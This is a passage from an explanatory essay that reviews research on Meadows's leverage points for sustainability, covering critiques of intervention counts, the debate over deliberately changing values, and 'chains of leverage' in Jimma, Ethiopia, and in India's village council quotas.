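| Engineering | 52 | Laboratory work on generating energy | Mostly parameters |
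| Technocratic | 125 | National energy policy and emissions | Parameters, feedbacks and design about equally, intent very rarely |
| Sociopolitical | 88 | Local food, health and behaviour | Design and intent more than average |
| Social-ecological | 36 | Global food production and damage to natural resources | Feedbacks and intent more than average, design less |

How a paper framed its problem also predicted how deep its proposed interventions were. Papers that treated a problem as technological mostly proposed changes to parameters, while those that treated it as social or political tended to propose changes to design and intent. Marine research seems to follow the same pattern. *Leverage points for addressing marine and coastal pollution* (Riechers, Brunner and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 2,417 papers and analysed 741 in depth. Most of this research approached pollution as a technical problem,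 and the review called for more work on institutions and values.

Dorninger and colleagues conclude that the way researchers see a problem limits the solutions they consider. That is probably true, but researchers also choose questions that their methods can answer. An engineer can calculate how much carbon dioxide a steelworks would save by using hydrogen in its blast furnace, but has no comparable way to test a new goal for the economy. Under either explanation, the overall percentages depend on the mix of disciplines. If the search had picked up more sociology and less engineering, a larger share of the research would have addressed deep leverage points, even though the interventions people actually made would have been the same.

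### Between 5% and 42% deep

Design counts as deep in the four-realm scheme, so 42% of the entries were deep. Yet Dorninger and colleagues conclude that researchers rarely address deep leverage points, and they list rules among the neglected ones even though rules belong to design.

This is partly because the largest group of design entries came from producing and sharing knowledge, which the reviewers coded as information flows (number 6). Dorninger and colleagues suspect a bias here, since scientists tend to recommend more knowledge. If this group made up half of the design entries, leaving it out would lower the deep share from 42% to 29%.

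There is a good case for leaving out at least some recommendations for further research, because they don't necessarily bring information to anyone who can act on it, which is what Meadows meant by information flows, number 6 on her list.

The result also depends on where researchers draw the line between shallow and deep. *Applying a systems thinking approach to evaluating the effectiveness of Africa's foodborne disease surveillance systems* counts places 12 to 4 as shallow and only the top three as deep. Drawing the line there lowers the deep share of the food and energy research from 42% to 5%, and only the lower figure fits the claim that interventions "rarely" target deep points.

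### Proposals for conservation and public health

Research papers are a poor guide to policy because governments may never adopt what a paper proposes, and they do a great deal that no paper describes. Some researchers have therefore looked at what conservationists and health officials do or recommend.

In *Transformative potential of conservation actions*, Arponen and Salomaa (2023) took a standard list of 30 kinds of conservation action, from managing a site to taking part in protests, and judged which of Meadows's twelve places each could affect. One of them drafted a table of strong and weak links from their own expertise, and both then took turns refining it using published research. They found that every kind of action had some potential to transform a system. Laws and regulations had the most strong links, with five. Three were in the realm of parameters, and the other two were to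 information flows and rules. Outreach was linked to all twelve places, but only the link to information flows was strong. Most of its links depend on what the outreach consists of, because the category covers everything from a short newspaper article to experiences meant to change how people relate to nature.

*Changes in the transformative potential of action proposals in Finnish Red Lists* (Arponen, Salomaa and colleagues, 2026) applies that table to actual proposals from seven assessments of Finland's threatened species and ecosystems, dating from 1986 to 2019. It focuses on 706 general proposals, setting aside those for single species. Depending on the assessment, roughly 70% to 85% of the proposals targeted at least one place in the realm of parameters, and 10% to 40% targeted the realm of intent.

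A proposal that touches both realms counts fully toward each of these figures, so although they look more extreme than the 41% for food and energy, they measure something different. If 100 proposals all touched parameters and 50 of them also touched design, 100% of proposals would touch parameters, but parameters would make up only 100 of the 150 entries, or 67%.

The counts showed no clear trend towards deeper places over the 33 years, but Arponen and colleagues found one when they read the proposals closely. Early assessments might recommend protecting a valuable site, while later ones also covered who should pay for it, who was responsible and how to involve the people affected. Much of this change is missing from the counts because every outreach proposal is recorded as targeting the same twelve places, whatever it involves.

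A count of proposals can also look shallower when earlier proposals succeed. In 1986 the assessors made many detailed proposals for revising Finland's Nature Conservation Act. A full revision came into force in 1997, and proposals about laws became less common afterwards. This partly explains why the count showed no trend towards deeper leverage points.

Public health researchers often use the Intervention Level Framework, which condenses Meadows's list into five levels: structural elements, feedback and delays, system structure, goals, and paradigm. *Whole systems approaches to diet and healthy weight* describes how Johnston and colleagues used it to sort the strategies in twelve reports on obesity, most of them by or for North American governments and health authorities. In *Systems change for the social determinants of health*, Carey and Crammond (2015) applied both this framework and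 Meadows's full list to 168 recommendations from five major British and European reports on health inequality. They placed 122 recommendations at the lowest level, structural elements, 60 at system structure, and 44 at feedback and delays, with some at more than one level. Few recommendations called for new rules. But changes to parameters became less common over time, and the later reports, unlike the early ones, included changes of paradigm.

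Local plans are similar. In *How do local authority plans to tackle obesity reflect systems thinking?*, Taheem and colleagues examined the plans of ten English local authorities and placed most of the actions at number 12, including cookery courses and staff training. They also found that two authorities had proposed something at ten of the eleven places they looked for. (They left out transcending paradigms as an unlikely task for a council.)

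Parameters attract a lot of attention in research, conservation and public health. But many of the same papers and plans also propose changes at deeper points, which we wouldn't expect from the guess that 95% or 99% of attention goes to parameters.

### The same measure at different depths

All these counts depend on judgement. Similar measures ended up at very different places, depending on who was coding them.

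| Kind of measure | Carey and Crammond | Taheem and colleagues | Arponen and Salomaa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnerships between organisations | 10 and 6 | 4 | 6, 4, 3 and 2, all weak |
| Evaluating what works | 7 | 6 | 8 and 6 |
| More funding | 7 | No separate category | Mainly 12, 11 and 10 |

How the studies classified partnerships affects their results most. Carey and Crammond split structure (number 10) into social and physical structures, counted links between government departments as structure, and found no recommendations at self-organisation (number 4). Taheem and colleagues counted food and exercise partnerships as self-organisation and found self-organisation in most of the plans. The partnerships in the two studies were not identical, but that does not easily explain a difference of six places.

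*Using systems thinking and the Intervention Level Framework to analyse public health planning for complex problems* cites earlier work in which coders reproducibly sorted activities into the framework's five levels. But coders can agree on a measure's level and still be wrong about how much it will achieve.

Deep categories also tend to include statements of intent. Taheem and colleagues placed aspirations under "paradigm", such as a promise that a city would be active and healthy. Only one of the ten authorities directly criticised the existing paradigm, by linking welfare reforms to hunger. The researchers recorded this difference, but a simple tally would count both as interventions at number 2. A council could therefore raise its score by adding a sentence about its vision, without spending money or changing any rules.

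### Why counting can't show that effort is misplaced

"Shallow" describes a position on Meadows's list, but it also suggests that an intervention is weak. If 58% of interventions are shallow, then 58% of the effort goes to weak ones only if the ranking is correct. Because that conclusion assumes the ranking, the count can't be evidence for the ranking. If researchers had labelled the four realms A, B, C and D, learning that 41% of entries were in A and 5% in D would give no reason to move effort from A to D.

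In *System Mapping of Antimicrobial Resistance to Combat a Rising Global Health Crisis*, Matthiessen, Hald and Vigre (2022) tried to estimate which interventions would do most against drug-resistant bacteria. They mapped the causes of resistance from published research, sorted possible interventions using Meadows's hierarchy, and assumed that the deep ones would have a more deeply embedded effect. The map may well help people see how hygiene, farming and poverty affect resistance. But because the order of the interventions came from the hierarchy, the study could not have shown that a shallow one works better, and its assumption about depth could easily be mistaken for a finding.

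Another argument is that shallow interventions don't work, because most interventions have been shallow and societies are still unsustainable. By the same reasoning, deep interventions don't work either, since they made up 42% of the entries. Neither conclusion follows, because governments may never have adopted the interventions, or may have adopted them on too small a scale.

Dorninger and colleagues write that changes to parameters may be vital to concrete improvements. They argue only that deeper characteristics limit how far such changes can go. This is the nesting claim again, which their count doesn't test.

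Arponen and Salomaa likewise recommend using their table only when nobody knows what an action has achieved. They left out most indirect effects as too hard to predict, and warn that this can understate the importance of shallow points. They point out that the list doesn't account for scale. A law restricting the hunting of one species and a law making companies compensate for their environmental damage are both rules, but they would have very different effects. A new technology that changes only parameters could, if adopted worldwide, achieve more than moving one endangered species to a new site, even if the move set off a reinforcing loop.

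### Measuring effect against depth

To find out whether deeper interventions achieve more, researchers have to measure depth and effect separately. Seferidi, Guzman-Abello and colleagues (2025) come closest to doing this with a computer simulation in *Actions against the double burden of malnutrition in Peru*. Peru has a growing number of overweight people and many children with stunted growth. The researchers built the model from published data and workshops with 36 people, including officials, health workers and mothers. They added six changes one after another, moving up Meadows's list.

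| Change added | Place | Result for overweight in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Higher prices for ultra-processed food | Parameters | No notable fall |
| Shorter delays in making policy | Delays | Little difference |
| Better monitoring of overweight | Feedback loops | Little lasting difference |
| No ultra-processed food in food aid | Rules | Negligible |
| No industry role in making policy | Rules | Some improvement, but the rise continued |
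| One shared goal for overweight and stunting | Goals | The rise stopped and even reversed |

This is weaker support for the ranking than it appears, because each scenario kept all the earlier changes. The final result therefore doesn't show what the shared goal would have achieved without higher prices, shorter delays and the other earlier changes. The two rule changes also had very different effects, because food aid supplies only a small part of what Peruvians eat, while lobbying was one of the main obstacles in the model.

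The assumptions matter even more. Higher prices failed in the model because food companies responded by producing and marketing more, yet nobody from the industry took part in the workshops and the researchers had little data on how companies react. In the last scenario, political will keeps growing until the country meets both of its targets, which comes close to assuming success. Seferidi and colleagues acknowledge that the results are sensitive to assumptions about political will and the industry's goals, and warn against using the model to predict the effects of particular policies.

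A fairer test would be relatively easy, because anyone can download the model. Each of the six changes can be on or off, so there are 64 (2⁶) combinations. Running all of them would show how much each change achieves alone and whether the shared goal still works without the other five changes. Repeating the runs with different assumptions about the food industry would show how much the results depend on those assumptions.

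A test with real interventions would take much longer. Researchers could list every measure that, say, 50 cities tried over ten years to reduce car traffic, including those that failed to pass. Leaving out the failures would make deep places look more effective than they are, because more attempts there probably fail. At least two people who didn't know the results would independently assign each measure to one of the twelve places. Other researchers would estimate its effect by comparing the city's traffic with traffic in similar cities, and record its cost and the size of the change it made or proposed. If Meadows was right, deeper measures should achieve more than shallow ones of similar cost and size, even after counting the failures.

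Such a study would have many tolls, parking charges and bus lanes to examine, but far fewer measures aimed at paradigms. Researchers might have to follow the paradigm measures for decades to find out whether they worked.

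## Changing worldviews as the deepest form of leverage

In Dorninger and colleagues' count of food and energy research, only 5% of the entries concerned a system's intent, meaning its goals and paradigms. Some sustainability researchers think this neglect explains why their field has achieved so little. They argue that lasting change has to begin with a change in what people believe and value, which they call inner transformation. Meadows's list of leverage points seems to support them, since paradigms and the power to transcend them are at the top.

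### Values, worldviews and paradigms

*Why social values cannot be changed for the sake of conservation* (Manfredo, Bruskotter and colleagues, 2017) defines values as goals and principles, such as security or equality, that guide people across many situations. A worldview is broader. *Is the 1.5°C target possible?* (O'Brien, 2018) describes it as a model of reality to which beliefs and values both contribute.

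| Term | What it is | Example from city traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | A judgement about one particular thing | The new bus lane is a good idea |
| Value | A goal that guides someone in many situations | Independence matters more than fitting in |
| Worldview | A general picture of how the world works | People make progress by mastering nature |
| Paradigm | Shared assumptions that people seldom state | Streets are naturally for cars |

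People with different values can share a paradigm. A commuter who values independence may want a wider road, while a parent who values safety wants railings along the pavement, but both assume the street is for cars. Changing either person's values could leave that assumption untouched.

Inner transformation has no agreed definition. Researchers use the term for a lasting change in any of these things, or in emotions, identity or capacities such as empathy. *Inside-out sustainability* instead uses the term "inner worlds" and keeps it deliberately broad, arguing that a vague term can bring disciplines together. The breadth also makes claims about inner change hard to test. For example, a course that made participants calmer without changing any of their beliefs could still count as a success.

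### The case for starting with minds

*Inside-out sustainability* argues that researchers almost never ask what leads an individual to act, though they can measure how much carbon permafrost holds, model the feedbacks that begin when it melts, or ask how a "post-truth" culture affects the response to climate change. The paper treats a healthy inner life as both a means to sustainability and part of the goal. It criticizes tax incentives for electric cars because they appeal to greed, one of the motives that the paper says should change.

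O'Brien, a geographer at the University of Oslo, draws on a distinction between technical problems, which experts can solve with better tools, and adaptive challenges, which require people to see the problem differently. O'Brien sees climate change as both, but governments treat it mostly as a technical problem.

O'Brien's alternative is a diagram of three nested spheres. The practical sphere at the centre contains changes in behaviour and technology, such as eating less meat or installing solar panels. The political sphere around it contains the rules and institutions that help or hinder those changes. The outermost sphere is personal and contains beliefs, values, worldviews and paradigms. O'Brien places the numbers and buffers from Meadows's list in the practical sphere, its feedbacks, information flows and rules in the political sphere, and its goals and paradigms in the personal sphere.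 Larger spheres have more potential leverage. O'Brien calls the diagram a heuristic that can accommodate different theories of change, not a theory in itself, and accepts that a new technology can set off political or personal change.

Goals don't fit well in the personal sphere. The OECD inferred that the goal of Ireland's transport system was more and faster travel, and that goal could survive even if every official privately preferred a different one.

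The Inner Development Goals turn the idea into a training framework that groups skills such as self-awareness and critical thinking under five headings. According to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Inner Development Guide*, the framework grew out of work with universities, business schools and sustainability experts, launched in 2021, and had some of its skills changed after an evaluation in 2025. Inner Development Goals' *Inner Development Guide* reports that a programme begun in autumn 2024 has trained more than 325 "ambassadors". This figure does not show whether they or their organisations did anything differently afterwards.

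The argument behind all this has four steps:

1. Systems arise from paradigms.
2. Paradigms exist in people's minds.
3. People can change minds on purpose.
4. Changed minds change systems.

### Where paradigms exist

Systems also shape the paradigms that, according to the nesting claim, give rise to them. Manfredo and colleagues cite research in China which found that people in rice-growing regions, where farming takes more cooperation, valued interdependence more than people in wheat-growing regions. In eastern Turkey, farming and fishing communities differed in a similar way from herders, who mostly work alone. These comparisons are not experiments, but they suggest that how people earn a living affects what they value.

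Manfredo and colleagues argue that a society's values exist in its routines, objects and institutions as well as in people's minds. They describe a 1993 study of the US Forest Service, which found that many employees thought the agency should put recreation and wildlife before timber. At work they still put timber first, because their jobs and the agency's norms required it. A programme to change these employees' values would have been redundant, because they already held the values it would have taught.

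People's assumptions about each other's views matter too. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber found in *Americans experience a false social reality* (2022) that 66% to 80% of Americans supported major climate policies, but Americans on average estimated that only 37% to 43% did. If people stay quiet because they think few others agree, publishing the true figures might change what they do without changing anyone's values. That would be an intervention in information flows, number 6 on Meadows's list.

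### Can people change minds on purpose?

Values can shift after a shock and then shift back. Manfredo and colleagues cite a study in which Americans gave more weight to social order and less to economic security just after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Four years later, their priorities had returned to what they were before. In another study, the values of ethnic Finns who moved from Russia to Finland changed at first but reverted within two years.

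Other surveys also find that adults rarely change their minds for good. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, followed Americans' answers to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour. Most of the changes were temporary or measurement errors. Lasting changes were somewhat more common among younger people and on high-profile public issues.

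If adults seldom change their values, a society's values shift mainly as younger generations replace older ones. Suppose 30% of today's adults hold a new value, 70% of each new generation will hold it, and 2% of the adult population is replaced each year. The share then rises by 0.8 percentage points a year and reaches half after 25 years.

Opinion can move faster than that. In Gallup's polls, American support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2023, about 1.6 points a year. Baunach (2012), in *Changing Same-Sex Marriage Attitudes in America from 1988 Through 2010*, found that most of the change in that period came from people changing their minds, and less from younger generations replacing older ones. Campaigners had worked for this change, though it is hard to say how much they caused. It was also a change of attitude to one issue, and many people may have made it by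 applying a value they already held, such as fairness, to a group they had previously left out.

Brief attempts at persuasion have small effects. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 short online interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The most effective ones raised belief in climate change by 2.3% and support for climate policy by 2.6%. Participants could also do a tedious task to have real trees planted, but none of the interventions made them do more of it. A longer programme might achieve more, but this experiment suggests that people's beliefs are easier to change than their willingness to act on them.

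### From changed minds to changed behaviour

The value-action gap is researchers' term for the difference between what people say they care about and what they do. In *Meta-analysis of human connection to nature and proenvironmental behavior*, Whitburn, Linklater and Abrahamse (2020) combined 37 samples totalling 13,237 people. People who felt more connected to nature reported greener behaviour, with a correlation of 0.42, so connection to nature accounts for about 18% of the differences in reported behaviour.

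A correlation can't show that connection to nature caused the behaviour. Gardening, for example, might increase both. But suppose the correlation is entirely causal and a course raises participants' connection to nature by 0.3 standard deviations. Their behaviour would then improve by about 0.13 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to just above the 55th percentile. If 1% of a country's adults took the course, the national average would barely change.

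Experiments also show a gap between changing people's intentions and changing their behaviour. In *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, Webb and Sheeran (2006) pooled 47 experiments that changed intentions, many on health. The interventions shifted intentions by 0.66 standard deviations on average and behaviour by 0.36, a little over half as much.

Surveys suggest that people who meditate have greener habits, but in *Meditating for the Planet* (2020), Geiger, Fischer and colleagues found no evidence that an eight-week mindfulness course made participants' consumption more sustainable. People who already care about the environment may be more likely to take up meditation.

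Even people who act on their values may choose actions that achieve little, as when a well-off environmentalist recycles everything but heats a large house. Moser and Kleinhückelkotten (2018), in *Good Intents, but Low Impacts*, surveyed about 1,000 Germans. Those who saw themselves as environmentally minded did more things they considered green, but income predicted a person's total energy use and carbon footprint better than that self-image did.

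Trying to change behaviour directly has modest effects too. Bergquist, Thiel and colleagues (2023), in *Field interventions for climate change mitigation behaviors*, combined ten meta-analyses covering 430 studies. After correcting for the tendency to publish positive results, they estimated an average improvement of about 7 percentage points, which fell to about 2 in the largest studies. Financial incentives and comparisons with other people worked best, and education and feedback worked least well. (Financial incentives did badly in the household energy trials, so the advantage of money may depend on the setting and the amount.)

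Believers in inner transformation could reply that private habits are the wrong thing to measure, because a new worldview might matter far more through how people vote or run an organisation. This is plausible but much less well tested. *Reconnecting with nature for sustainability* proposes, as a working hypothesis, that a society can't become sustainable unless people's inner connections to nature change, and acknowledges that there is little research on whole societies.

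### The dispute over conservation values

Some conservationists have hoped for a change in society's values since at least 1949, when the American ecologist Aldo Leopold called for a "land ethic". Manfredo and colleagues concluded that deliberate attempts to change values are unlikely to work. Families, organisations and cultures reinforce existing values, which change substantially only after upheavals such as war or mass migration, or during long processes such as industrialisation. The researchers recommend working with the values people already have. A programme in Kenya, for instance, enlisted Maasai warriors, who had gained prestige by killing lions, to protect lions instead. The warriors kept their standing, so the programme didn't have to change what they valued.

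Ives and Fischer, in *The self-sabotage of conservation*, replied that conservationists defeat themselves if they work only within the values that are driving species extinct, such as the pursuit of endless growth. They pointed out that women would still be unable to vote if everyone had assumed the social order couldn't change. They also cited Paul O'Neill, who changed the culture of the aluminium company Alcoa by insisting on workplace safety. They argued that the shortage of documented cases of deliberate value change isn't evidence that it can't happen.

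Manfredo, Bruskotter and colleagues, in *Revisiting the challenge of intentional value shift*, answered that the hope of deliberately shifting values had no case studies to support it. They argued that new behaviour usually comes first and that values follow once it has become routine. They therefore preferred to change rules and information flows, which act on behaviour. Both count as deep in the four-realm scheme, so both sides look beyond parameters but disagree about whether to target design or intent.

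Manfredo and colleagues use "value" to mean basic goals such as security, while Ives and Fischer include capitalism and consumerism. Giving women the vote changed a rule and accompanied new attitudes to women, but it doesn't show that campaigners changed anyone's basic goals. O'Neill was Alcoa's chief executive, so he could change the company's rules as well as appeal to its values.

An example from Manfredo and colleagues suggests that values are easier to disrupt than to change in a chosen direction. China's one-child policy unintentionally weakened the tradition of caring for elderly parents, because there were fewer children to provide the care. Manfredo and colleagues also point to the suffering caused by forced cultural change, such as the attempts to assimilate Native Americans, and ask how people who disagree about values would choose which ones to promote.

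In terms of expected leverage, Ives and Fischer focus mainly on the size of the effect, and Manfredo and colleagues on the low chance of success. The need for a change does not make it more likely. But Ives and Fischer ask only that people who want transformation spend "at least some of their time" on deep leverage points. Even a small chance of a very large effect can justify some effort, though neither side estimated how much effort.

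### Minds, power and interests

Another objection, a political one, is that talk of inner change may distract people from oil companies, which can go on selling oil however mindful their customers become. Critics often cite BP, which promoted a personal carbon footprint calculator in the 2000s. *Scaling behaviour change for a 1.5 degree world* challenges the emphasis on individual responsibility and calls for urgent structural changes, though it accepts that lifestyles must change too.

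There is some evidence that an easy solution can reduce support for a harder one. *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) describes six experiments in which people were less willing to support a carbon tax when they could also support a milder measure, enrolling households in green energy by default. None of the experiments involved inner change, but a promise that new mindsets will solve the problem could have the same effect.

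O'Brien would answer that the political sphere is part of the model, and that beliefs affect who has power and who thinks change is possible. Few people join a campaign they expect to fail. *Inside-out sustainability* likewise accepts that inner change is unlikely to be enough and that researchers must study it together with institutions and politics. This answers the objection in principle, but in practice a company may be happier to pay for a self-awareness course than to accept a rule that costs it money, so inner work could still replace political work.

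Inner change can also create new forms of power. *Inside-out sustainability* suggests that universities could consider strength of character when promoting staff, which would give managers a reason to judge their colleagues' inner lives. O'Brien warns against imposing values on others and treating people as "objects to be changed", a danger that grows as AI systems become more persuasive.

### Is transcending paradigms an intervention?

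Someone who persuades a city that streets are for people has changed the city's paradigm, which is number 2 on Meadows's list of leverage points. Number 1, the power to transcend paradigms, would mean being willing to give up even the new view. Anyone who is certain that the world needs one particular worldview, including an environmental one, does not have that power.

Number 1 on Meadows's list is an ability of the people who intervene, not a part of the system, so her wording, "to keep oneself unattached" to any paradigm, reads like advice to them. Belshaw notes in *TB872* that Meadows called it a "kicker" in 1997.

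An institution could try to build the same flexibility into its work. A transport department might require its planners to test every road scheme against two rival theories of traffic, or let each policy expire after ten years unless someone makes a fresh case for it. These interventions are useful, but they are rules (number 5), and they would work even if everyone in the department remained attached to a single paradigm. Any change to the system meant to put number 1 into practice is likewise an intervention at another point on the list.

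Number 1 therefore makes more sense as advice than as the strongest of twelve interventions. It gives no guidance on which goals to pursue, and a propagandist who believes in nothing can also choose whichever paradigm is most useful. But it helps with Forrester's worry that people find the right leverage point and push it the wrong way. For example, a planner who is sure that wider roads cure congestion will take each new traffic jam as a sign that the roads are still too narrow, while one who holds that belief loosely can ask whether the last widening caused the jam.

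## Chains of leverage between shallow and deep changes

The dispute over conservation values was about whether to begin with people's values or the rules they live under. Either may achieve little alone, as with the Forest Service employees' concern for wildlife or New York City's power to lower speed limits. Some researchers therefore now study how changes at several depths support each other, instead of looking for the one best place to intervene.

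*Earth stewardship* illustrates this with the abolition of slavery in the British Empire. In 1787 twelve influential religious men began to argue that slavery was immoral. Over the next 46 years, boycotts and public campaigns changed what people found acceptable, and European beet sugar offered an alternative to sugar grown by slaves. Local committees lobbied members of Parliament, which banned the slave trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833, with compensation for slave owners. According to *Earth stewardship*, probably none of these would have been enough alone. Nobody can test which were necessary, but some clearly depended on others, as boycotts needed people who already objected to slavery.

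### What counts as a chain

Riechers, Fischer and colleagues developed the idea of a chain of leverage in *Operationalising the leverage points perspective for empirical research* (2022). Riechers, Schaal-Lagodzinski and colleagues turned it into a four-step method in *‘Chains of leverage’ as way to identify and foster transformative potential* (2025). They define a chain of leverage as several elements of a system, at different depths and at levels of government from local to global, having a "synergistic impact on one another", which means that they achieve more together than they would separately.

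A chain has to connect leverage points at different depths, and it can include customs and beliefs that no government adopted. It can also exist without anyone planning it, and may hold a harmful system in place. A policy mix is a set of policies that governments use together, which may all be at the same depth. For example, a country that raises its fuel tax and cuts its subsidy for company cars has a policy mix but not a chain, because both measures are parameters.

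A chain also differs from a feedback loop. The elements of a loop can all be at the same depth, as when falling bus use and worsening service reinforce each other. In a chain, influence may run in only one direction, for instance from a national goal to a law and then to a price.

The 2025 paper is not entirely consistent about this. It defines the elements as affecting one another, which implies loops, but it also describes sequences in which one change leads to the next. If influence runs one way, someone who wants to break a chain can remove the goal at the start, which should eventually weaken everything that depends on it. But if the later elements also reinforce each other, they may survive without the goal.

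### The four steps

1. **List the system's important elements and sort them by depth**, using the four realms (parameters, feedbacks, design and intent). Specific elements are easier to sort. "Farm policy" could belong to any realm, but a requirement to use fertiliser is a rule and belongs to design.
2. **Mark each element as dominant, alternative or disruptive**, and note the highest level of government at which it operates. Alternative elements already exist but have too little influence to shape the system. Disruptive ones, such as political turmoil, interfere with the others.
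3. **Link the elements into chains.** The analyst merges similar elements, draws arrows between those that support each other, and shows the influence of each by the size of its circle. A chain is coherent if it has elements at every depth and no important link is missing.
4. **Choose where to intervene.** The options are to create a missing element or link, strengthen a weak one, weaken a dominant chain, or reduce a disruption.

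In a simplified example, Riechers and colleagues draw a system whose unsustainable elements form a complete chain. The sustainable elements include goals, feedbacks and parameters but no institution to connect them, so one option is to start an initiative that does. Looking only for the deepest leverage point would have led to work on goals, even though the system already has sustainable ones.

### Two chains in Jimma

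Riechers and colleagues apply the method to farming in Jimma, a zone of about 3 million people in south-western Ethiopia. Nearly 90% live in rural areas, where they depend mostly on subsistence farming. They grow maize, teff, sorghum and other grains to eat, and coffee and khat, a mild stimulant, to sell.

The national government and local communities both want people to have enough food. The government plans to achieve this by raising productivity and cash income, while local people rely more on Dado, Dabo and Diddaro, which are informal institutions for sharing labour and knowledge.

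Manlosa (2019), in *Leveraging livelihoods for a food secure future*, describes one of these, the didaro, based on a survey of 365 people in the zone and longer interviews with 30 households. Families with neighbouring fields plant similar crops at the same time, and each guards one edge of the combined area against wild animals. The animals keep coming, but the families lose less of their harvest.

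The table sets out the two chains. The entries for feedbacks and parameters are illustrations, based partly on Manlosa's fieldwork.

| Realm | National chain | Local chain |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Productivity and cash income | Shared and secure livelihoods |
| Design | National development plans, a requirement to use fertiliser | Dado, Dabo and Diddaro |
| Feedbacks | Income from crops pays for more fertiliser and better seed | Helping each other builds trust, which makes further sharing easier |
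| Parameters | Amount of fertiliser per field | Hours each family spends on guard |

The national chain does not always work as intended. Manlosa found that farmers who didn't apply fertiliser often risked losing access to their land. Many households reported selling livestock to pay for fertiliser without getting a bigger harvest, which left them with less to fall back on.

Riechers and colleagues conclude that the national chain has more power and is eroding the local one. They derive three kinds of leverage point:

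- Strengthen the local chain by spreading its knowledge and institutions to higher levels of government and linking them to national programmes that fit.
- Dismantle or rebuild the national plans and the goal behind them, so that alternatives have room to grow.
- Reduce disruptions such as political turmoil, or use them to weaken the dominant chain.

Some evidence supports the claim of erosion. *Resilience principles and a leverage points perspective for sustainable woody vegetation management* (Shumi, Wahler and colleagues, 2023) reports on 34 discussions about trees and forests with 17 groups, from poor farmers to university researchers. All 17 groups said that traditional norms and institutions were deteriorating. But national policy may not be the main cause. Farmers told Manlosa that falling coffee prices and livestock disease had left households less able to help each other. If they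 are right, treating sick livestock might do more for mutual help than rewriting a national plan.

The local chain is also less fair than it looks in the diagram. In a didaro, men agree with other men on what to plant, and women who would prefer a different crop sometimes have to give way. Strengthening the institution in its current form could also strengthen men's control over what is planted.

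The national chain may have done some good. The World Bank's *Ethiopia Poverty Assessment 2014* found that the share of Ethiopians living in poverty fell from 44% in 2000 to 30% in 2011, and attributed much of the improvement to growth in agriculture. These findings don't show that the fertiliser requirement helped anyone in Jimma, but they are a reason to find out which parts of the national chain work before dismantling it.

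### When rules change attitudes

In the campaign against slavery, a new belief led to new laws. Changes to rules or parameters can also change beliefs.

The best-known evidence from Ethiopia for this second direction concerns women's position in farming communities. It appears in Manlosa's thesis and in *Leverage points for improving gender equality and human well-being* (Manlosa, Schultner and colleagues, 2019). The researchers interviewed people in three communities in Jimma and held ten group discussions with 85 residents about changes over the previous ten years.

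The government that took power in 1991 had made women's rights a national goal. It required land certificates to include wives' names, and local officials encouraged women to attend public meetings and farm training. More women went, learned about farming directly instead of through their husbands, and took on more work in the fields. As they showed what they could do, some men began to doubt the belief that women could not manage a farm. Residents estimated that the share of households where husbands and wives made decisions together rose from about a quarter to about three quarters in the ten years before the study.

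In terms of the four realms, a change in national intent led to new rules (design), which raised the number of women taking part (parameters). This in turn affected local attitudes (intent). Change therefore ran in both directions, from deep to shallow and back, and the effect on local attitudes came from a shallow change that is easy to count.

The evidence for that last step is limited because the study relied on people's memories and had no comparison communities without the reforms. Manlosa and colleagues write that no intervention directly challenged unequal norms, yet residents repeatedly credited government training on equality, and one man recalled officials telling them that women could do everything. Attitudes may have changed because of that message, the women's example, or both.

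Land rights changed much less in practice than on paper. Families still passed land to their sons, and no daughter had gone to court to claim a share. Women from some of the poorest households didn't know about the reform.

Such gaps matter because, when a result needs every link in a chain, the most leverage is often at the weakest link, whatever its depth. Suppose a widow keeps her land only if her name is on the certificate, she knows her rights and she can win in court. If the chances of these are 90%, 20% and 50%, and they are independent, 9% of widows keep their land. Putting every wife's name on a certificate would raise this to only 10%, but informing enough women that 60% know their rights would raise it to 27%.

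### Stronger evidence from India

India provides a better test of whether a legal change can alter beliefs. A 1993 constitutional amendment reserved a third of village council leader positions for women, and in the areas studied, officials chose which councils to reserve at random. Researchers could therefore compare villages that had to have a woman leader with otherwise similar villages that did not.

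For *Powerful Women* (2009), Beaman, Chattopadhyay and colleagues played villagers a recording of a council leader's speech, read by either a man or a woman. In villages that had never had a seat reserved for women, men rated the leader as less effective when a woman read the speech. This bias disappeared in villages where the quota had brought in a woman leader, and men there also associated women less strongly with domestic work. After two elections with the quota, more women stood for and won seats that were open to everyone.

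Because the villages were chosen at random, the quota probably caused these changes. Experience corrected villagers' beliefs about what women could do, but their stated preference for male leaders did not change. A rule can apparently change some parts of a system's intent more easily than others.

The quota was a rule, which the four-realm scheme already counts as deep. England's charge for plastic bags, introduced in 2015, is a case that starts from a price. According to *Earth stewardship*, people of all ages and incomes used fewer bags within a month, and support for other charges on plastic waste rose. The charge seems to have made people more willing to accept similar policies, but this is a much smaller change than a new view of consumption.

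Governments can use such effects to decide the order of reforms. *Earth stewardship* describes how Germany and California built up their climate policies by first making clean technology more affordable, then addressing fairness, then redesigning institutions, and finally dealing with free riders. Each step made the next one easier. Starting with the most ambitious measure might have provoked opposition that earlier, smaller measures could have reduced.

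### What the method leaves to judgement

Riechers and colleagues say that an analysis of chains should rest on data, for example from interviews, workshops or models, but their own paper generated no new data. For Jimma, they took the elements from earlier studies and used their long experience of the region to decide how the elements fit together and how large to draw each circle. Experience is valuable in a place with few statistics, but the circles have no units, so nobody can check whether one should be twice the size of another. A second team might draw different arrows and choose different interventions.

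Sorting the elements is less of a problem. Three of Shumi's colleagues each classified the problems and solutions from the group discussions by depth, then combined their results. Analysts could also draw the chains independently and report how often they agreed.

Riechers and colleagues also chose Jimma because it has two coherent chains, so the case shows how the method works but not how often such chains exist. They call one chain sustainable and the other unsustainable before they look for leverage points, so the advice to strengthen the first and weaken the second follows almost automatically. A district official with a small budget can't use this advice to decide whether to begin with fertiliser rules, labour sharing or animal disease, because the fourth step includes neither costs nor chances of success.

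Local people may have little say in the choice. Most of the people Shumi and colleagues interviewed could name ways to weaken the dominant rules and goals, but many felt unable to act on them.

### How to test a chain

Nobody has yet followed up an intervention chosen this way in Jimma. A test could start with two teams drawing the chains separately and writing down what they expect to change, in what order and by when. Researchers could then recruit 80 communities and assign them at random to four groups of 20:

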